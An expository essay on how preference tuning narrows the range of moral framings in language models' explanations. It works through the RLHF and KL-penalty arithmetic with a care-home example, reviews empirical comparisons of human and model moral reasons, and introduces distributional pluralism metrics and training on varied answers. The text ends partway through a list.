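# Distributional and steerable pluralism as remedies for narrow moral vocabulary in language models

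## Moral vocabulary and how training narrows it

People often ask large language models whether somebody acted rightly, and the models usually answer with a judgment and some reasons for it. Models tuned on human ratings tend to draw those reasons from a smaller set of moral concepts than people use on the same cases. This narrowing is called flattening, and it becomes visible only across many answers. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to build models that reflect the variety of human values, have described three designs that might reverse it. A model could reproduce the spread of views in a population, adopt a perspective on request, or lay out the range of reasonable positions.

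### One verdict, four framings

A woman promised her father that he would never enter a care home. Years later he needs more help than she can give him at home, and she moves him into one. Suppose four people all think she did wrong. One says he will be lonely and decline faster there, which is a reason about his well-being. Another says he had made plain how he wanted to live and she overrode him, which is a reason about autonomy. A third appeals to filial duty, saying that a daughter owes care to the father who raised her and she has passed it to strangers. The fourth says she broke her promise.

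These people all share a verdict, the judgment that the act was wrong. They differ in framing, the moral concept in which an answer states its reasons. This difference is more than phrasing, because each objection depends on different facts. If the father thrives in the home, with friends and good nurses, the objection from well-being lapses but the objection from the broken promise remains. If he releases his daughter from the promise a month before the move, the objection from the promise lapses, though a believer in filial duty may still object. If a neighbour had made the promise, filial duty would not apply. The framing also affects how she should make amends. If the problem is his well-being, she should visit more or find a better home. If the problem is the promise, she owes him an explanation and probably an apology, however good the home is.

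A framing doesn't settle the verdict either. Someone who starts from well-being can conclude that she did right, because he is safer with nurses at hand. Someone who takes promises very seriously can hold that this one stopped binding her once she could no longer keep it safely.

Counting moral words is a poor way to tell which moral concepts a model uses. "She went back on what she told him" applies the concept of promise-breaking without the word, and a count can wrongly include "a promising care home." An answer can also mention a promise without relying on it. "I know you promised, but what counts is that he is safe" has a well-being framing, since nothing in its reasoning depends on the promise. Agreement on verdicts is even weaker evidence of which concepts a model uses, because a model could match the majority verdict on every dilemma in a test and explain every one of them by harm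 and well-being.

Rare moral concepts are most at risk. A concept is rare if it appears in a small share of human moral explanations, either in general or outside one community. Filial duty, for example, may be an unusual reason outside the communities where people cite it every day.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where prejudice built into a society's shared concepts keeps an important part of people's experience from being understood, by others and often by themselves. One of her examples, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, is women who were sexually harassed at work before there was a name for it.

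Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, extend the idea to AI systems, which they think can erase or distort the experiences of marginalised groups. The father in the care home differs from those women because he and everyone around him know what a broken promise is. But if the assistants his family consults discuss only his comfort and safety, the concept of a broken promise goes unused in a case where it applies. This problem is related to the one Fricker describes, but it is milder and different in kind.

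### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. It continues documents, and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on building assistants, gives an example. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, an executive order, a deadline for internet gambling rules and facts about the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a finished assistant, stops after two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

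The untidy base model is attractive for moral framings because, given the care-home story and the words "She was wrong because", it should continue with each framing about as often as the writers of its training text would. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the training objective, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. Over many similar passages, the model keeps that penalty low by matching the proportions in the data. The paper presents this as an approximation, since repeated passes over the same data, or hints in the surrounding text, can upset the proportions. The writers are also internet users, who are not a representative sample of humanity.

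Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three kinds. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example answers to respond in question-and-answer form. In preference tuning, it learns which of several possible answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning, it trains on problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics. No checker can decide whether the daughter's fault was a broken promise or a neglected duty, so the choice between framings depends mostly on the example answers and on preference tuning. Preference tuning is especially relevant because, in Lambert's account, it works largely on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify, and answers that give the same verdict in different framings differ in this way.

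In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces two or more answers to each of a set of prompts, and raters mark the one they think is better. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. The reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, assigns a single number, the reward, to each pair of prompt and answer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly toward the same optimum, so the algebra in the next few paragraphs applies to it too.

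Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that "human preferences" are in practice the judgments of annotators, and that a project manager or client often decides which values those annotators should put first. Many raters are now AI models. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for direct methods now contain the judgments of a strong AI model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model grades answers against a written list of principles. The derivation depends only on how often raters prefer each framing, whether those raters are people or models.

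### The arithmetic of narrowing

The derivation starts from the way a reward model represents a choice. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B depend on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Adding the same amount to every reward does not change the formula's result. Solving the formula for the gap between A's and B's rewards gives the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose A over B.

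The adjustment of the assistant comes next. Fix a prompt, and write b(y) for the probability that the base model gives answer y, p(y) for the probability after tuning, and r(y) for the reward. Developers look for the p that maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / b(y))

The sum on the left is the average reward. The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and unrestrained optimisation finds answers that exploit its errors.

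The solution takes a few lines, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in an appendix. The probabilities have to sum to one, so one adds a multiplier λ for that constraint, differentiates with respect to p(y) and sets the result to zero:

r(y) − β (ln(p(y) / b(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln p(y) = ln b(y) + r(y)/β + c, where c is the same for every answer. Exponentiating both sides gives

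p(y) ∝ b(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

So the tuned model keeps the base model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. When one compares two answers the constant cancels, which leaves a simple rule for the odds between them:

tuned odds = base odds × exp(reward gap / β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to explain lost diversity. Modest, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and the effect is steeper when β is smaller.

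In the care home example, suppose the base model explains the daughter's fault by the father's well-being 90% of the time and by the broken promise 10% of the time, and that raters comparing the two explanations prefer the well-being answer 90% of the time. Both figures are invented for illustration. The raters' odds are 9 to 1, so the fitted reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. At β = 1, the multiplying factor is exp(ln 9) = 9, which raises the base odds from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. The promise framing falls from 10% of answers to one in 82, or 1.2%. At β = 0.5, the factor is 81, the odds are 729 to 1, and the promise framing's share is about 0.14%. In general, the odds in favor of the well-being answer are 9 raised to the power 1 + 1/β.

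| β (price of leaving the base model) | Odds, well-being to promise | Share of promise framing |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 27 to 1 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 81 to 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 729 to 1 | 0.14% |
| 0.1 | about 31 billion to 1 | practically nothing |

At β = 0.5, a user would have to ask the question about 730 times, on average, to see the promise framing once. Its probability is still above zero because the exponential factor is always positive, so tuning leaves the support (the set of answers with nonzero probability) unchanged. But fewer answers are likely enough for anyone to see. Support matters for repair because no reward can raise the probability of a framing whose base probability is exactly zero.

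This result occurs because the majority counts twice, once in the text that the base model learned from and again in the ratings. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) works out the general two-answer case. At β = 1, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split only if the base model was evenly divided. If the base model had started at 50/50, the same raters would have produced a 90/10 split. The paper also shows that replacing the Kullback–Leibler penalty with other distance measures in the same family does not remove the distortion.

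The same group of people can produce both 90% figures. If one person in ten would explain the case by the promise, and everyone, when rating, picks the answer closest to their own explanation, the base model learns a 90/10 split from what these people write and the reward model learns a 90/10 preference from what they choose. The optimum is still 81 to 1, even though the raters are representative and none is prejudiced against talk of promises. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that annotators tend to favour text to which base models already assign high probability, which is some reason to expect the two figures to favour the same explanation in practice too.

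Milder preferences reduce the promise framing less at β = 1, but still reduce it greatly at low β. If raters choose the well-being answer in only 60% of comparisons, the promise framing appears in 6.9% of answers at β = 1 but only about 0.2% at β = 0.1. With no penalty, any majority is enough to eliminate the minority's answer. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, raters split 51 to 49, and pure reward maximisation leads the model to produce the majority's answer every time.

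If raters chose each framing half the time, the reward gap would be zero, the factor would be 1, and the promise framing would keep its 10% at any β. The penalty and the reward maximisation therefore narrow the split only when the framings differ in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues stress the drawback that, when rewards are equal, no choice of β will raise a rare answer relative to a common one. Raters would have to prefer the promise framing outright, and even if they chose it in 90% of comparisons, it would only draw level at β = 1, with a 50% share.

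### What the calculation leaves out

The model behind these numbers pools its raters by giving each answer a single reward, so it cannot distinguish a population in which one person in ten always prefers the promise framing from one in which each person prefers it a tenth of the time. Both produce a reward gap of ln 9. Sorensen and colleagues object to this pooling in particular, because preference tuning then fits an average preference and treats variation between people as noise. Xiao and colleagues cite two well-known projects with substantial disagreement among trained labellers or between labellers and researchers, at rates of 37% and 23%.

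The calculation also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Real runs stop earlier, and a model that moves only part of the way from 9 to 1 toward 81 to 1 loses less diversity. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping weakens the effect, but the model is still moving toward a skewed target.

In practice, the penalty usually ties the assistant to a copy of the model that has already gone through instruction tuning, so b(y) should stand for that copy. Instruction tuning can shift the split in either direction before any rater has seen an answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on example answers leaves some models less varied than their target and others more varied, depending on the model and the data.

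Each framing also covers thousands of differently worded replies, and the formula applies to each reply separately. The totals for each framing match the table exactly if all the promise answers earn one reward and all the well-being answers another. If rewards vary within a framing, the highest-scoring replies dominate it, and a few very well written promise answers could keep the whole group's share high. The answers raters see would also differ in length, warmth and detail, so the reward gap between two framings may partly reflect features with no moral content.

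Length also complicates the other side of the formula. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, the reference model usually gave almost all the probability to one answer in the pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect length is the cause, because each extra word multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one. Their experiment shows that starting odds between whole answers can be far more lopsided than 9 to 1, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of moral framings, and those odds can't be derived from the algebra.

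The formula does make clear that a wider spread of framings needs a different target, different ratings or a different way of asking. Sorensen and colleagues gave names to three kinds of pluralism that a model could have:

- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a stated population does.
- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective, value or group named in the request.
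- Overton pluralism, after the political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable: the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, usually within one response.

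## How the moral concepts in model answers differ from those people use

The mathematics of preference tuning predicts that models will use a narrower range of moral concepts than people do, but this has to be tested on real assistants. Researchers need to collect reasons from people and models on the same cases, because verdicts alone can't show whether they frame moral questions differently.

### Same verdict, different principle

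Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, did this for 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, a well-known test of moral judgment. They chose 100 from each of its five parts: commonsense morality, deontology (here, whether an excuse releases somebody from a duty), justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three people from a pool of five annotators judged each scenario, as did seven models. Three of the models were commercial systems that the paper calls frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2), and the other four were smaller open ones.

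The frontier models' verdicts matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of the items, about as often as pairs of annotators agreed with each other (88.1%).

For commonsense morality, deontology and justice, people and models also had to pick reasons from fixed lists. When they judged a commonsense act wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles: harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, reparation, beneficence (doing good to others), gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness. The list goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several basic duties and that none of them always outranks the rest.

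Because a respondent could tick several principles, Machidon and colleagues compared the lists by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles two lists share divided by the number of different principles on the two lists combined. The score ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Suppose that in the care-home case one annotator ticks harm and promise-keeping, and another ticks promise-keeping and respectfulness. They share one of three principles, so the overlap is 0.33.

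| Reasons compared | Annotators with each other | Frontier models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, excuse items (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse (share of pairs agreeing) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Reason in justice items (share of pairs agreeing) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

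On commonsense items, the overlap between people and models is 0.350, about five-sixths of the 0.420 overlap among people. The 0.350 is less alarming when compared with that figure than with a perfect score of 1. The 0.687 overlap among models is more telling. Three systems from rival companies gave much more similar reasons than the annotators did, so somebody who consulted all three would hear less variety than somebody who asked three of the annotators.

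High overlap between models on each item doesn't by itself show flattening, because three models could tick identical lists every time and still use all ten principles evenly over the whole set. The share of ticks each principle received is more direct evidence, and it is mixed. On commonsense items, harm made up 41.3% of people's ticks but 34.7% of the frontier models', which goes against the idea that models reduce everything to harm. The models cited respectfulness more (25.7% against 18.4%), while people more often cited promise-keeping and truthfulness. Harm and respectfulness together make up about 60% of ticks for both groups. These figures show that models weight the principles differently from people, but they are weak evidence that models use fewer of them.

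The loss is clearer in the excuse items, where people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle (26.9% of their ticks). Models cited it far less, and cited harm, respectfulness and justice more. Machidon and colleagues point out that a promise binds because of an earlier commitment and somebody's reliance on it. A reader who responds only to how bad the present scene looks will miss both.

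In one item, a driver is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he says no, because he stole the car. Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant, since the toll is due whoever owns the car. All the models marked it as morally wrong, which is true of the theft but isn't why the excuse fails. In a milder item, a dog owner says he need not walk the dog soon because he walked it yesterday. All the annotators marked this as irrelevant, but several models again chose "morally wrong". Across all the excuse items, people chose "irrelevant" most often (37.9% of the time), while frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

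This difference complicates the finding about promises. Respondents ticked principles on an excuse item only if they had treated it as a moral matter, and models treated such items as moral more readily than people did. Some of the models' ticks for harm and justice may therefore come from items like the toll booth, where most people ticked nothing, which would lower promise-keeping's share of the models' ticks. The shortfall is still notable because promise-keeping was on the list the models chose from.

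A model's high agreement with people's verdicts did not show that its reasons were similar to theirs. Claude and Gemini agreed with the human majority almost equally often, but Gemini's reasons differed from people's substantially more than Claude's did.

Five annotators are a small sample of "people", and these five share a broadly Central European background. The fixed lists also limit the study, especially for rare moral concepts. They don't include filial duty, for example, so an annotator who thought the daughter had failed her father in that way would have had to tick a more common concept, gratitude or beneficence, instead. The study can therefore detect that models neglect a concept only if that concept is on a list.

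### Which concerns models pass over

Larger studies mostly use moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues. Its current version sorts moral intuitions into six categories: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which covers purity and degradation). These categories are coarse, and promise-keeping, for example, doesn't have its own.

In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one for each moral foundation. In one dilemma, a manager at a software company learns that a product exposes its users' personal data. The care option is to tell the users at once and help them protect themselves. The loyalty option is to work on the flaw within the team first, and the sanctity option is to stop all other projects and cleanse the software.

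A model with no preference would choose each foundation about 17% of the time. Seven of the nine models chose care or fairness 60% to 65% of the time. All nine chose loyalty 3% to 6% of the time and sanctity 3% to 10%. Of the other two models, Llama-3-70b chose authority most often, and Claude-2 failed to settle on a single option in 24% of cases.

The results changed when the researchers offered one action at a time and asked whether the model would take it. GPT-4o accepted 83% of the sanctity options offered alone but chose only 7% when it had to pick among all six options. That gap is consistent with finding several actions acceptable and preferring one, as a person might. The change in ranking is harder to explain this way. Fairness ranked fifth of six when GPT-4o considered options singly and first when it chose among them, while sanctity fell from second to fifth. Jotautaitė and colleagues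 nevertheless rate GPT-4o as the most consistent of the nine models.

How moral concerns rank against each other is probably a better guide to how models explain themselves than whether a model endorses each concern separately. When a user asks whether somebody acted rightly, the answer has room for one or two leading reasons, and a concern that the model would endorse if asked about it directly may almost never be one of them.

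More recently, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models assign blame differently when the story changes point of view, or when the prompt asks for the explanation before the verdict, even though the moral evidence stays the same. Those shifts concern verdicts, but they are a reason to distrust any measurement of a model's moral concepts that relies on a single prompt format.

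Jotautaitė and colleagues had no human respondents, so their figures cannot show that people would choose differently from the models. GPT-4o wrote both the dilemmas and the options, and the researchers concede that it is difficult to make all six options equally compelling. For example, many people would reject the option of cleansing the software.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compares 21 models' ratings of 116 brief descriptions of bad behaviour with ratings from an earlier sample of Americans. The scale ran from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). On average, models judged breaches of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty, where one item describes an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did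 last year.

For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings, so there is little reason to expect the difference to fade as models improve. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for. This is possible, but it doesn't quite fit the finding that models cite truthfulness less than people do on commonsense items.

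A severity rating is closer to a verdict than to a framing. A model might rate the employee's joke as a small matter and still explain what is wrong with it as disloyalty. Likewise, a model that chooses to warn the software users could cite fairness as the reason. Both studies therefore show which concerns models give less weight to, but only by inference that those concerns also appear less often as reasons. Reasons written without a checklist give this inference some support. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that the ten most common values made up 81.6% of models' value mentions but 35.2% of people's.

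### Whether tuning removes the concepts

None of these comparisons follows a model through its training, so they can't show that preference tuning caused the gap. The narrowness could also come from the training text or from the example answers used in instruction tuning. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared models before and after preference tuning, but the concepts it tested have little to do with morality.

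The researchers wanted to know whether a model can stand in for a population of different individuals, or only for one individual answering many times. In their first task, a simulated person is asked twice to name the colour that goes best with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". Real people are fairly consistent with themselves on this task and differ more from one another, as expected if they hold different associations. If all the answers came from a single shared set of associations, two answers from one person would differ as much as answers from two people. The score measures the gap between these two kinds of variation, and people average 15.82.

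To simulate individuals, Murthy and colleagues either made the model's word choices more random or put text before the question, such as a description of a person's age, home town and job. No model reached the human score. In a second task, with questions like whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, they estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Only a few models reached those levels, and none of them were preference-tuned. Most models showed no increase from animals to politicians.

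The comparison covers five pairs of open models. In four pairs, both models had already been fine-tuned in some way, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of preference tuning. In four pairs, the preferences also came from AI raters. The preference-tuned model generally showed the same diversity as its partner or less, except in models built on Google's Gemma at some randomness settings. The arithmetic leads one to expect this result, but the models were small, with seven billion parameters each, and choosing a colour for the word "obligation" is very different from giving a reason to honour an obligation.

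If tuning narrows what a model expresses, it might do so by erasing concepts or by leaving them unused. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for the concepts inside seven base models and their seven instruction-tuned counterparts. Each layer of a language model turns text into a long list of numbers. The researchers fed the models about 200 short scenarios for each of five foundations (they left out liberty), plus a set that broke only social conventions, and averaged the numbers for each set. To get a direction for loyalty, for example, they subtracted the conventions average from the loyalty average. They could then measure how far any new text lay along that direction. They also tested their directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

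All five foundations were detectable in all seven base models, with loyalty the weakest. Post-training changed their strength differently across model families. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral-7B, but made all five less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. When Yu and colleagues added a foundation's direction to a model's internal numbers while it filled in a moral questionnaire, its score for that foundation rose, and subtracting the direction lowered the score. The change in score was close to proportional to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation.

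*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found distinct directions for all six moral foundations in three other base models. The average similarity between directions was about 0.22 to 0.27, on a scale where 1 would mean a single all-purpose detector for moral content. The directions were already distinct early in pretraining.

So preference tuning doesn't create these broad moral distinctions or generally destroy them. That is encouraging for attempts at repair, because restoring a concept the model still represents is easier than teaching one it lacks. But the experiments measure only recognition, and a model can recognize that a story is about betrayal without ever giving betrayal as a reason when asked for its judgment. The experiments also test only five or six broad foundations, so they show little about finer concepts such as filial duty.

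### Many moral words, few framings

One study seems to contradict the claim that tuning flattens models' moral language. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They report that preference-tuned models use a substantially richer moral vocabulary than base or coding-tuned ones, with more terms for rights, dignity and fairness.

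The comparison with base models is weaker than it sounds. None of the 13 models is clearly a true base model, and the contrast rests mainly on a Qwen model specialised for programming. Coding-tuned answers were also shorter, averaging 198 words against 241 for the general assistants, which leaves less room for moral terms. The finding is still plausible, because people who ask an assistant for moral advice will often have seen dignity, autonomy and compassion in the same paragraph.

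Individual answers can be rich in moral concepts even when flattening has narrowed the range across answers. Suppose a model answers twenty family dilemmas and mentions the same five concepts every time: well-being, autonomy, respect, fairness and compassion. The whole set then contains only five concepts. Now suppose twenty people each write one line giving a single reason, and together they mention twelve, including a broken promise, a neglected parent, ingratitude and favouritism. Their set covers more than twice as many concepts, though each answer contains only one. A tuned model may also combine in one answer what a base model would spread over several samples, which would raise the number of concepts per answer while making the answers more alike.

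Kasat and colleagues' other results fit this reading. They graded every answer on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment, through social expectations and law, to abstract principles. Models' answers fell in the top two stages 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for people. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.40 for one about breaking a promise and 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues call the answers "logically indistinguishable", but this overstates the result, because two answers at the same stage can appeal to different concepts. Still, we would expect models to appeal to abstract principles this uniformly if their answers are rich individually but narrow as a group.

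The findings do not conflict once the two quantities are separated, but none of these studies measured both on the same moral cases. Doing so would require many answers from the base, instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one model, and coders who recorded both the concepts each argument mentioned and the one it depended on. Until someone does this, the claim that preference tuning narrows moral framings rests on the arithmetic, the colour and similarity tasks, and differences between people and finished assistants.

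*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) presents a stronger challenge. It uses MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote marking schemes listing the points a good analysis should make. Earlier tests had graded models' free answers against these schemes. Zhu and Lazar had the models write their own marking schemes, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the schemes of three frontier models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' content, while the same models' free answers scored 68% to 72%. The gap was larger for four small models, whose schemes captured 81% to 86% and whose free answers scored 54% to 58%.

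The models evidently encode many considerations that their free answers leave out. Some of the shortfall in those answers, however, comes from the marking. When Zhu and Lazar had models reword the 44% of criteria that were too specific by the benchmark's own rules, average scores rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The capture figures may also be too high, since Mistral 7B, a small early model, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

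Models' schemes also contained 2.26 times as many unique points as the philosophers', in a sample chosen to favour the philosophers. About four-fifths of that surplus falls under two headings, practical wisdom and epistemic humility, which include advice such as separating facts from assumptions or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. This advice is useful for thinking about a dilemma but adds few moral concepts. The rest of the difference is more substantial. Deception, dignity and humiliation appeared far more often in the models' schemes, while general duties and rights appeared more often in the philosophers'.

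The benchmark's rules require each criterion to reflect what most good answers would include, so the criteria tend to omit rare moral concepts, even apt ones. A model could meet every criterion without mentioning filial duty, for example.

The difference between listing considerations on request and volunteering them also matters in practice. An assistant told to list every consideration in the care-home case may well include the broken promise. If the daughter asks only whether she did wrong, the answer may cover just her father's comfort and safety, and if she has forgotten the promise, she has no reason to ask for the list.

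## Matching the spread of human views

Distributional pluralism requires an assistant's explanations to vary as people's own do. If one person in ten objects to the broken promise in the care-home case, about one in ten of the assistant's explanations of the case should include that objection. This targets flattening more directly than the other two remedies do, because flattening is a pattern across many answers.

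### What has to match

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, write the goal as

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_human(y | x, g)

where x is the question, y is an answer, and g is the reference population, the people whose answers define success. For every question and every answer, the model's probability should be close to the share of that population who would give the answer. The human side is always an estimate from a sample.

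Nobody can test the formula without specifying g, the population being matched. Sorensen and colleagues, who introduced the definition, concede that it is unclear which population a general-purpose assistant should match and that many open-ended questions have no frequency data. Both problems apply to moral explanations.

A good average can also hide large errors. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still correctly predicts an even split overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. Likewise, a model could mention filial duty as often as a country's people do overall, but hardly ever mention it when answering for the communities where the concept is common.

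The choice of y matters even more here. Survey researchers usually let y be an answer option such as "strongly agree", which is close to a verdict. To reverse flattening, y must instead stand for the framing. Wu and Bodhwani note more generally that matching answer frequencies does not show that a model has recovered people's reasons. The main experiments on distributional pluralism use survey options, short answers or random draws, so they can show whether the method works, but not whether it works for moral concepts.

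### Two measures of mismatch

The simpler measure is total variation:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the two shares for each answer. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. In the care-home example, people appeal to well-being 90% of the time and to the promise 10% of the time, while the tuned model at β = 1 gives 98.8% and 1.2%. Both gaps are 8.8 percentage points, so the total variation is 0.088. This score is low even though the model has lost almost nine in ten of its promise answers.

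Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the penalty used in preference tuning. That divergence becomes infinite if people give an answer to which the model assigns zero probability. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids this by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions and has a maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) with natural logarithms, or 1 with base-2 logarithms. The care-home pair scores 0.021. Some researchers report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.14 for this pair. Figures from different papers are therefore often not directly comparable.

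### Why cross-entropy fits frequencies

To train a model toward the human distribution, developers can collect answers from the reference population and adjust the model to make each one more probable. The loss on a single answer is −ln Q(y). Averaged over the population, it becomes the cross-entropy:

−Σ P(y) ln Q(y)

In the care-home case, if the model gives the promise framing with probability q, the loss is −0.9 ln(1 − q) − 0.1 ln q. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/(1 − q) = 0.1/q, so the loss is lowest at q = 0.1, the human share. The loss is 0.325 at that point, 0.452 if the model gives the promise framing 1.2% of the time, and 0.693 if it does so half the time. As q approaches zero, the loss grows without limit. Statisticians call a loss with its minimum at the true distribution a proper scoring rule.

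Preference tuning has no such minimum, because its reward pushes the model towards the best-rated answer and its penalty pushes it towards the base model's proportions, regardless of those of the population. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the loss of diversity persists as preference data grow.

Cross-entropy training can fit only the proportions in its examples. Instruction tuning also uses cross-entropy, so if its examples give one approved answer to each question, a model that fits them perfectly will be narrow.

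### How post-training affects the match

Sorensen and colleagues gave early evidence in 2024 that tuning makes models match the spread of human answers less closely. They compared base models and their tuned versions with people in Japan, the United States and Germany on international survey questions, and with a global sample on a personality questionnaire. Against American answers, the Jensen–Shannon distance rose after tuning from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The only exception was GPT-3, whose tuned version matched people more closely on the personality questions, but the researchers could not confirm that the "base" model they used was a true base model. They presented the results as initial support for a hypothesis, and all of these models are now old.

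Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. Their dataset, Psych-201, holds transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. For each response, they recorded −ln of the probability that a model gave to what the participant did, which is again the cross-entropy loss. They compared base models with post-trained versions in three recent open families: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3.

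Base models predicted people better than their instruction-tuned and reasoning counterparts in almost every direct comparison. Their average advantage was 0.11 standard deviations over instruction-tuned models and 0.14 over reasoning models. These gaps are small but growing. In successive generations of Qwen, the gap for instruction-tuned models went from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, while the base models kept improving.

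Lost randomness explains only part of the gap, because post-training also changes which answer the model ranks as most likely. Adding randomness cannot correct that change. Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced how often the model predicted people's choices correctly. If post-training had only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, accuracy would have stayed the same. The dataset includes moral tasks, such as the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare, but these record people's choices without their reasons.

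Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to draw from simple stated distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the total variation distance between each stated distribution and 200 draws. For OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage of training, the average error rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems.

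Instruction tuning and preference tuning added about equally to the error, so the mathematics of preference tuning explains only part of it. Mistral 7B, whose developers describe instruction tuning but no preference tuning, also got worse. Further training does not in itself increase the error. A Qwen model trained further on a large amount of code and other plain text had a slightly lower error than its base (0.168 against 0.203), while the instruction-tuned version of the same base reached 0.540.

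### Training on varied answers

These results suggest training on examples with real variety. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) does this with more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Some tasks record how different people answered opinion questions or rated chatbots. Others contain interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given form, or draws from a random process. Each task has a description, a set of outputs and, where needed, an input for each output, such as the survey question.

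The method starts from a base model and repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a task, with its description and a set of examples, often all from one person.
2. Shuffle the examples.
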